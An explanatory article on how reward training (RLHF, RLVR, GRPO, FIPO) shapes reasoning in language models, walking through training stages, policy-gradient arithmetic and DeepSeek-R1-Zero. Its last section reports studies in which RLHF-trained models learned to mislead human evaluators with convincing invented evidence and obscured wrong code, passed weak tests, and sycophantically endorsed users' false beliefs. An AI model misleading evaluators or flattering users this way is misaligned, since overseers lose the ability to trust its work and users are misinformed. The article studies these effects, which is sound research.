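# How reinforcement from feedback shapes reasoning in trained neural networks

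## What do reward, feedback and multi-step reasoning mean for a neural network?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system by scoring what it does and making the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, apply it late in training, after a network has learned to predict trillions of words of text. The scores come either from people's judgements or from programs that check answers. Models trained this way do much better on problems that take several steps, especially in mathematics and programming. Researchers still disagree about why, given that a score on a final answer contains no instructions for reaching it.

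A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together turn an input into an output. Training changes these numbers, but what drives the changes differs between stages of training. An arithmetic problem from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes the differences easier to see. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. How many apples does it have now? The answer is 9.

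### From predicting text to earning rewards

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The cafeteria had 23 apples and used 20, which left", a good model puts most of the probability on "3". To write text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The draw is usually random, so the same question can produce different answers on different attempts.

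Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The network starts with random parameters and predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure shifts the parameters so that the tokens that actually came next get a higher probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximising, on average over the training texts, the sum Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. This objective favours correct arithmetic over incorrect arithmetic only to the extent that correct arithmetic is more common in the text. The resulting network is called the base model. Given the apple problem, a base model may continue with a solution or with another question, as if from an exercise sheet, since web pages contain both.

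Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses material selected for quality or relevance, much of it mathematics, code and worked solutions. Developers often also lengthen the stretch of text the network can take in at once. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes about 1.9 trillion tokens of mid-training, while other developers use a small fraction of that. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the purpose is more to teach habits that reward training can later strengthen than to add knowledge. These habits include checking a result, backing out of a dead end and splitting a problem into parts.

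Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The network gets questions paired with good answers, written by a person or another model, and learns to imitate the answers. The formula is nearly the same as before, but the sum runs only over the tokens of the answer, given the question. For the apple problem, the answer might read "23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9", and training raises the probability of each of those tokens.

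In reward training, the network produces its own attempts at a problem, something scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the data and checkpoints for every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, along with a timetable for the 32-billion-parameter version. Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 44 days. Mid-training, on 100 billion tokens per run, took a day and a half. The last three steps were fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Together they took about nine days, roughly five of them for reinforcement learning. The team later continued the reinforcement run for another 21 days on fewer processors and got a better model. Days of computing are a poor measure of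 how much a network learns, so even a stage this short could teach it a lot.

Developers often call a network a "base model" even after it has gone through mid-training. The mid-training data for Olmo 3 Base, for example, deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning. So when somebody finds reasoning in a base model, it may have come from ordinary web text or from worked solutions that the developers added. Training stages can also repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reward training, points out that the recipe for the open model DeepSeek-R1 ran fine-tuning, then reinforcement, then both again, with the second round of fine-tuning using the best outputs of the first round of reinforcement.

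### Policy, rollout and reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each available action in each situation. For a network that plays chess, the situation is the position on the board and the actions are moves. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the policy is the network's next-token probabilities. An action can also be longer than one token. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) treated each line of a solution as one action.

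A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, from the end of the question to the end of the answer. The reward is the attempt's numerical score. Suppose a model makes four rollouts on the apple problem and they end in 9, 27, 9 and 3. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the average reward of 0.5 is the model's accuracy on that problem. The policy gives each rollout a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Making a rollout more likely therefore means raising the probabilities of tokens in it, including those in the intermediate steps.

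An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the individual steps. The two differ when faulty steps lead to a correct answer. For example, the rollout "23 − 20 = 4. 4 + 6 = 9." contains two mistakes that cancel, so it earns the full outcome reward but loses process reward at the first step. Uesato and colleagues collected process labels by asking human annotators to find the first step with a major mistake. They counted every step before it as correct, and that step and everything after it as incorrect. They needed people because they had no reliable program for judging intermediate steps, whereas checking a final integer takes one comparison. In the best earlier result they cite, 14% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained at least one faulty step.

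Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) differ in where the reward comes from. In RLHF, it comes from a second network, the reward model, which developers train on human preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI asked hired labellers to rank several outputs for the same prompt, trained a reward model to predict which output the labellers would prefer, and used its score as the reward. In RLVR, the reward comes from a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function. For a word problem, the function extracts the last number from the rollout, compares it with the known answer, and returns a fixed reward for a match and 0 otherwise.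 A human judge of the apple problem may prefer a clearly explained 9 to a bare one, and may also be persuaded by a fluent argument for 27, whereas the program checks only the final number. But the program needs a question with a checkable answer. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), JetBrains chose RLVR for Mellum 2 because every prompt came with such a check, which let the developers avoid a reward model whose errors could overwhelm the training signal.

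The source of a reward doesn't determine whether it covers individual steps or the whole response. People provided the process labels used by Uesato and colleagues, which apply to individual steps. People also provide the preferences behind RLHF, but there the reward model usually scores the response as a whole.

The objective in *Tulu 3* also includes a penalty that is standard in RLHF. Training maximises the average of v(x, y) − β · KL, where v(x, y) is the checker's reward for response y to prompt x, KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a large β, even a small change in the policy must bring a large gain in reward to raise the objective. This affects what reward training can create, because the penalty holds the network near the behaviour it learned in earlier stages.

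### Steps on the page and steps inside the network

Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate results that later steps depend on. In the apple problem, the intermediate result is 3, the number left after lunch, and the next step adds 6 to it. A model that had memorised this question could also print 9 without reasoning, so the answer alone doesn't show whether a model reasoned.

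The model can write down the 3 before the answer, as part of a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes out on the way to its answer. Or the network can compute something equivalent to 3 in its internal activity while producing a single token, and print only the 9. Writing the 3 down helps because each token takes one pass through the network's layers, so a model that answers at once can do only a limited amount of computation. A model that first writes "23 − 20 = 3" gets many more passes, and the "3" is then part of the input for every token that follows.

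Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra passes alone explain the benefit. They prompted models to write a row of dots, as long as the equation the problem called for, before answering. Accuracy was about the same as without any steps. It was also about the same when the models gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. So for those models it mattered that the steps had content and that they came before the answer. These results don't show that the written steps are a faithful record of what the network computes, and Wei and colleagues left that question open.

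### A short history

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" mainly found that large models solve more problems, with no rewards involved, when the prompt includes worked examples with the steps written out. The prompt put eight such examples before a new question, and the model continued the text. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%. In the paper's illustration, a model answers a question about apples with 27 after examples without steps, and with 9, the correct answer, after examples with them. The method did little for small models, and it mostly made those below about 10 billion parameters worse. Because a prompt changes no parameters, whatever produced the additional right answers in the large models must have been in the network already.

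Two months later, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a model on its own reasoning steps. In each round, the model writes a solution to every problem in a large set, and the program keeps only the solutions that reach the right answer. In the apples example, it would keep solutions ending in 9 and discard those ending in 27. The researchers then fine-tune the original model on the kept solutions and use the resulting model to start the next round. Zelikman and colleagues noted that this approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. They tested the method on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that got less than 1% of two-digit additions right when prompted with worked examples. After 16 rounds it reached 89.5% on sums of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on answers without steps.

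They also ran into a limit common in this field. Problems the model never solves add nothing to the next round of training, so the loop eventually stops making progress. To address this, they showed the model the correct answer, asked it for steps leading there, and trained it on those steps as though it had found them unaided. This helps, but it departs from pure reward because the hint supplies information that the model's own attempts did not.

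In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, with one attempt each, while the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. The announcement leaves out the algorithm, the training data and the network that o1 started from, so readers cannot tell how much of the jump from 12% to 74% came from the rewards. The results still persuaded other developers, and by October 2026 almost all current language models were reasoning models or offered a reasoning mode, according to Raschka's *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* (2026). Raschka describes a reasoning model as essentially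 a conventional one with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) added.

### Created or brought out?

Suppose a base model reaches 9 on the apple problem in 20 of 100 rollouts before reward training and in 95 of 100 after it. Training may have made a solution the model already had more common, or it may have taught the model something new. The first explanation is probably right for a problem this easy. Researchers disagree about hard problems, where the base model seldom or never succeeds.

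A good deal of evidence suggests that reward training mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The argument began largely with a finding by Yue and colleagues, described in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), that reward-trained models do better than base models when each gets a few attempts per problem, but base models often catch up when both get very many. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short run of reward training fixed the model's answers to 29 problems, but the base model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. Over 2,000 more training steps, however, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the researchers regard as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

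In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial task of rewriting strings of symbols, so that they knew everything the network had seen in pretraining. Rewarding only the final answer led the network to solve new problems that it had rarely solved after pretraining alone, even with far more attempts. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), still lists the relative importance of pretraining and later training as an open question.

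Part of the difficulty is deciding what "already there" means. If a base model occasionally writes out both lines of the apple solution, it already has the reasoning in a fairly plain sense. If it can subtract and add but never does one after the other unprompted, it has only the parts, and two researchers could agree on every measurement of it yet disagree about whether training that joins the parts has created anything new.

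## How does a reward for the final answer change the steps before it?

Training a model on scores from a program that checks only the final answer still changes the steps the model writes before it. Each score applies to the whole rollout, including the steps. Some ways of working lead to right answers more often than others, so over many rollouts training makes the more successful ones more likely.

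### A model with two strategies

Suppose that on some kind of problem a model works carefully with probability 0.1 and otherwise guesses. Careful work gives the right answer 80% of the time, and guessing does so 20% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26.

If p is the probability of careful work, the expected reward is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, which grows by 0.6 for each unit of p. But training cannot set p directly. The network produces a score for each option, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. With two options, only the difference between the scores matters, which equals the log-odds of careful work, log(p/(1 − p)). A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds is therefore 0.6p(1 − p),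 which is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.054 when p = 0.1. Training raises the log-odds by this slope times a small step size.

Now let p be 0.001. Careful work is still 60 percentage points better than guessing, but the slope is only about 0.0006, roughly ninety times smaller than before. At p = 0 the slope is zero. A softmax never gives an option a probability of exactly zero, but a strategy that appears once in a billion rollouts is effectively absent. The effect an outcome reward can have therefore depends heavily on what the model already does occasionally.

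In practice nobody knows the 80% and the 20%, so the training program has to estimate the slope from rollouts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the derivation for language models. The expected reward is the sum, over all possible rollouts, of each rollout's probability times its reward. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. So the slope of the expected reward, called the policy gradient, is the average, over sampled rollouts, of the reward times the derivative of the rollout's log-probability. Because the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, the reward multiplies one term for every token, including those in the steps before the answer.

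The two-strategy model shows how noisy the estimate is. A right answer from careful work raises the log-odds of careful work by 1 − p, or 0.9, while a right answer from a guess lowers them by p, or 0.1. Wrong answers earn 0 and leave the log-odds unchanged. Lucky guesses make up 18% of all rollouts and careful successes only 8%, so most rewarded rollouts lower the log-odds of careful work. The average change is still positive, at 0.08 × 0.9 − 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.054, because each careful success changes the log-odds nine times as much as a lucky guess.

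Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise. The difference is called the advantage. If the baseline is the average reward of 0.26, the advantage is +0.74 for a right answer and −0.26 for a wrong one. A wrong guess now affects training too, raising the log-odds of careful work by 0.026. Liu and colleagues show that a baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen token leaves the average slope unchanged. In the example, the slope stays at 0.054, while the variance of the estimate falls by about 45%.

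### GRPO, term by term

Most of the open work on reasoning models uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward to come from each point in the text, and uses the prediction as the baseline. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same question and takes their average reward as the baseline. Training maximises the average, over questions, of

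(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ rᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ] − β KL }

where G is the number of rollouts in the group, |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i, and t runs over those tokens.

Aᵢ, the group-relative advantage, is the rollout's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives the same value. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, because the standard deviation is smaller. Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never gets right.

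The ratio rᵢₜ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. It starts at 1 and moves away from 1 if the developers make several updates on the same batch. Clipping limits this change. With ε = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.10 stops contributing to the update once its probability rises above 0.12 in a correct rollout or falls below 0.08 in a wrong one. The *DeepSeekMath* run made only one update per batch, so every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect.

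The limit applies to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so it is tight for rare tokens. A token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before it stops contributing to the update. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Ring-Zero*, which applies reward training to a base model with a trillion parameters. They argue that a base model seldom writes step-by-step derivations because the tokens that begin them have very low probabilities. Their objective caps the ratio but lets every token keep contributing.

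The last term, β KL, is the drift penalty from RLHF, applied here as a separate term instead of being deducted from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, but many later recipes set it to zero. One reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that the penalty in RLHF keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate, while a program that checks answers stays accurate without it.

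If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Such a group may still pull the policy towards the reference copy, but it contains no information about how to solve the problem. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of a mixed group, one with both right and wrong answers, as 1 − μᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ, where μ is the model's success rate on the question and N is the number of rollouts. At the two-strategy model's success rate of 26%, a group of eight is mixed 91% of the time. At a success rate of 1% or 99%, it is mixed only 8% of the time. STaR, the self-training loop of 2022, stalled on problems the model never solved, and GRPO also gets nothing from problems the model always solves.

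*Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and found that 43% and 49% of the recorded GRPO updates were wasted because their gradient was zero. DAPO, a common variant of GRPO, avoids this by sampling until each group contains both right and wrong rollouts, but this requires more sampling.

Even a group with both successes and failures can miss a rare method that works. Suppose half of a model's rollouts on a question succeed, and one in twenty succeeds by an unusual method. A formula from Plyusov and colleagues gives a 66% chance that a group of eight is mixed but contains no example of the unusual method. The chance is 45% for groups of two, where both rollouts often get the same reward and the model learns nothing, and 19% for groups of 32. When the method is missing from a mixed group, the update makes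 the sampled correct solutions more likely, and since probabilities sum to one, the missing method can become less likely. With eight rollouts per question, giving less weight to groups with many successes raised the share of maths problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%.

### What happened to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known test of rewarding only the final answer is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, published in Nature in September 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model tried maths and coding problems and received a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. Reward training produced nearly all of the improvement on the AIME 2024 maths competition,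 raising the share of problems solved from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-R1, which went through further training stages with human supervision, reached 79.8%, according to Nature Asia.

The responses also became much longer. Liu and colleagues tested both networks on 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Correct responses averaged 621 characters before reward training and 4,965 after it, while incorrect ones went from 1,039 to 8,206.

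Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) relays DeepSeek's report that the model used the extra length to check its own work, although nobody had shown it how. The two-strategy arithmetic suggests how this could happen. If rollouts that include a check end in right answers more often, an outcome reward makes checking more common, provided the model already checks sometimes.

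Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base the prompt format that DeepSeek had used and found a fair amount of self-reflection before any reward training. In one response, the model breaks off a calculation about Pascal's triangle, writes that it is overthinking, and starts again. To count such cases, the researchers combined a search for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again" with a second language model's judgement, since each method alone produced false positives. Nearly all the base models they tested showed self-reflection.

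R1-Zero's base model already reflected on its work occasionally, which undercuts the claim that self-checking appeared from nothing. But R1-Zero did so more often, so the reward may still have done much to turn an occasional "wait" into a habit of rechecking. It is less clear whether the habit helps. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared responses with and without self-reflection. On nearly half of these questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because a model may well be more likely to reflect when an attempt is already going badly.

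### How much of the extra length is an artefact?

Liu and colleagues identify the factor 1/|oᵢ| in the GRPO objective as a possible cause of growing response length, which people often take as a sign of deepening thought. The factor divides each rollout's contribution by its length. If two wrong rollouts each have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a push of −0.0058 in a 100-token rollout but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one. Long wrong answers are therefore penalised less per token. Among right answers, the short ones get the stronger push per token. All five open-source PPO implementations that the researchers inspected contained the same division, although the PPO formula as they state it does not.

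"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" introduces Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. The paper compares the two objectives by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each. Response length rose with reward under both. Under GRPO, it kept rising after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter at similar accuracy.

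Nobody has measured how much of R1-Zero's growth comes from this bias, and there are reasons to doubt that it is the main cause. R1-Zero's correct responses grew eightfold, as much as its incorrect ones, even though the bias favours shorter correct responses. This evidence isn't decisive, because the same parameters produce both kinds of response, so a tendency to write at length could spread from wrong answers to right ones. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek's training included the division. *DeepSeekMath* includes it in the GRPO formula, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) omits it.

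Responses can also grow longer without the division. Tang and colleagues left it out of their first training stage to encourage longer responses, which grew so long that training became unstable. In a later stage they added the division to restrain length. Their result is compatible with the apparently opposite finding by Liu and colleagues, because the effect of the division depends on how often the model is right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the division shortens responses when accuracy is high and lengthens them when accuracy is low, and that in GRPO the two effects roughly balance.

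*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained one copy of a model only on positive advantages and another only on negative ones, using Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The early jump in length appeared only in the copy trained on negative advantages. So, at least on this task, part of the growth came from pushing the model away from failed attempts, without reinforcing any successful long solutions.

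The bias is most convincing as an explanation for long wrong answers late in training, particularly in small models. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that under GRPO, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers were longer than its right ones, as the bias predicts. Even without the bias, though, hard problems would produce the same pattern, because they lead to both longer attempts and more errors.

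### One reward for thousands of tokens

Under GRPO, every token in a rollout shares one advantage. If a rollout runs for 5,000 tokens and goes wrong at token 4,000, training penalizes the 3,999 sound tokens before the mistake as heavily as the mistake itself. In the apple problem, two mistakes that cancel out both get a positive advantage. The problem of working out which parts of an attempt deserve the reward is called credit assignment.

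Averaging over many rollouts can in principle show which steps deserve credit for a right answer. Sound steps appear in right and wrong rollouts alike, so the rewards and penalties they receive largely cancel, while a step that raises the chance of success appears more often in right ones. But this takes many rollouts, and probably only a small part of the text matters. *FIPO* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by the same team in which reward training left the next-token probabilities unchanged at over 98% of positions. *ASTERISM* (2026), a paper on models that read several images, lists the main ways of dividing the credit. PPO uses a second network to give each token its own advantage. Another method restarts rollouts from intermediate steps to see how often they succeed from there. A third updates only the tokens where the model was most uncertain, which works as well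 as updating all of them or better. Developers can also use process rewards.

FIPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, keeps the single outcome reward and needs no second network. For each token, it measures how far recent updates have changed the probability of the text that follows. Let Δₖ be the change in the log-probability of token k since the rollout was generated. For token t, FIPO computes the sum Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ Δₖ over all k from t onwards, with γ set so that a token's influence halves every 32 positions. It then multiplies the token's advantage by the exponential of this sum, limited to between 1 and 1.2. If updates have made every following token 0.1% more likely, this weight is about 1.05, and at 1% it reaches the 1.2 cap. Tokens that lead into text the training is already reinforcing therefore get updates up to 20% stronger, in both right and wrong rollouts.

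Looking ahead in this way has a mathematical basis. Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, write the exact change in expected reward between an old and a new policy as the average of R Σ (rₜ − 1) Γₜ. Here R is the reward, rₜ is the probability ratio for token t, and Γₜ is the product of the ratios of all later tokens. PPO and GRPO in effect set Γₜ to 1, which is accurate only while the policy has changed very little. Using the whole product would remove the error, but a product of thousands of ratios can vary greatly between rollouts. FIPO's weight resembles this product, but it discounts distant tokens and caps the total.

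Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base with FIPO on DAPO's published set of maths problems and compared the results with DAPO's. Accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, peaked at 58% and settled at about 56%, against 50% for DAPO. On AIME 2025 it was 43%, against 38%. The average FIPO response grew from about 4,000 tokens to more than 10,000, while DAPO's stayed near 4,000. In sample responses to one problem, whose answer is 540, the model at the start of training listed the steps of a solution without carrying any of them out, and answered 1,176. After DAPO training, it calculated the answer correctly and stopped at that first result. Midway through FIPO training, it used the added length to solve the problem with one method and then confirm the answer with another.

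It is less certain how much of the gain comes from better credit assignment. The FIPO run used twice as many problems per update as the DAPO run. Ma and colleagues doubled the number because FIPO's results were hard to reproduce with the smaller one. One run peaked at about 60%, but others stalled. They don't report a DAPO run with the larger number. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a difference of six percentage points is fewer than two problems.

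Their pilot study on a 7-billion-parameter model gives more reason for caution. FIPO reached 40% on AIME 2024, compared with DAPO's 36%, and responses did not get longer. Shortening the half-life from 32 tokens to 8 left the score at 40%, even though it keeps the weights so close to 1 that, as the researchers note, the method nearly reduces to the baseline. The FIPO runs at this size also sampled 32 rollouts per problem, compared with 16 for DAPO, and allowed longer responses. Either change could account for the difference.

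*Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* divides the credit differently, by comparing the probabilities the model gives each token with and without hindsight. Its gain was mostly in speed. It reached overall accuracy comparable to GRPO's with one rollout per problem instead of eight, and trained 1.2 times as fast on maths and 2.3 times as fast on ALFWorld. Neither method checks whether a step is true, so mistakes that cancel each other out can keep earning credit.

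## What do human judgements teach a model about reasoning?

A program that compares final answers gives full credit to a solution whose mistakes cancel out, and no such program exists for most of what people ask a chatbot. Human judges can help with both problems because they can read the steps of a solution and compare two essays or two pieces of advice. But reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people can supply, so RLHF uses a reward model in their place. Anything the judges overlook, and any error the reward model makes in predicting their judgements, affects what the chatbot learns.

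### From comparisons to a reward

People who judge whole answers usually compare two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns such comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1.1 gives 75%. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra output that produces a single number, the score. Training adjusts it so that the formula gives the labellers' choices as high a probability as possible.

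Correctness affects scores fitted to labellers' choices only to the extent that labellers notice it. Suppose hurried labellers compare a terse, correct solution to a hard problem with a polished but wrong one, and 60% choose the polished one. The best-fitting scores then put the wrong solution ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that a small lead like this can have a large effect once training optimises the reward. Training usually includes a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from a reference model. Ideally, it would end by multiplying each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescaling the results to sum to one. If β is 0.1 and the model originally gives the polished wrong solution 10% of the time and the terse right one 90%, the lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds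 of the wrong solution by about 58, raising its share to 87%. Real training usually stops well short of this end point but moves in the same direction.

Shapira and colleagues also work out when optimisation makes a behaviour more common. If a response either shows the behaviour or doesn't, the change in its frequency is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the original model shows it. The same factor limited the growth of careful work in the two-strategy model. So optimisation amplifies a bias that the model already shows sometimes, but barely changes a model that is nearly certain of the right answer. They add that an answer-checking program that favoured wrong answers would have a bug, whereas a preference reward that favours them may accurately record what the raters liked.

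### Exam scores and persuaded evaluators

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that RLHF had almost no effect on average exam performance. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the GPT-4 base model averaged 73.7% and the version after RLHF averaged 74.0%. Scores on individual exams moved in both directions. The score on the quantitative part of the GRE, the American graduate admissions test, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the score on SAT maths fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. OpenAI concluded that RLHF doesn't substantially change what the base model can do. However, multiple-choice exams test recall as well as reasoning, and the comparison leaves out free-response questions, where a model trained to follow instructions probably has an advantage that doesn't come from better reasoning.

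In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to spot. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote programs, which the researchers checked with an average of 34 tests per problem.

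The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of such arguments and once with a reward model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. 45 paid evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

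| | Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programming, reward from two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

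True accuracy barely increased in any of the three cases. The evaluators were choosing between two answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random.

The written arguments had changed more than the answers. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators had to rely more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. They spent about as long on outputs from after training as on those from before, so they weren't being lazy.

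When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the original reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The programming result is weaker evidence about RLHF than the other two because that training run used no human preferences. It mainly shows the effect of a poor set of tests, which could also occur in RLVR. The models were also small, and evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more mistakes. Still, the reading results show fairly clearly that a model can get better at supporting its answer without getting much better at choosing it.

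### Agreeing with the user

Judges may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. If a user poses the apple problem and adds that the answer is surely 27, a sycophantic model may write steps that lead to 27, although it would reach 9 without the user's suggestion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

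One common explanation for sycophancy is that raters like responses that agree with them, and RLHF trains the model to agree. It draws on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which used 23 features of responses to predict which ones people preferred in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. People also preferred truthful responses, other things being equal.

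Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weaker and less consistent preference for agreeable responses. Their study, from Meta, separates cases where the facts supported agreeing with the user from cases where the user needed correcting. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, with ties in the rest. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was right, for example when the user had made a true factual claim. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured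 the less agreeable one.

A weak preference in the data can still have a strong effect on the model. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response was preferred about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data. That is close to the 60% in the worked example, where full optimisation took the wrong answer from 10% to 87%. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement with false beliefs, and that this shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. The effect depends heavily on whether the reward model learns when agreement is appropriate. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, data full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement in general is rewarded.

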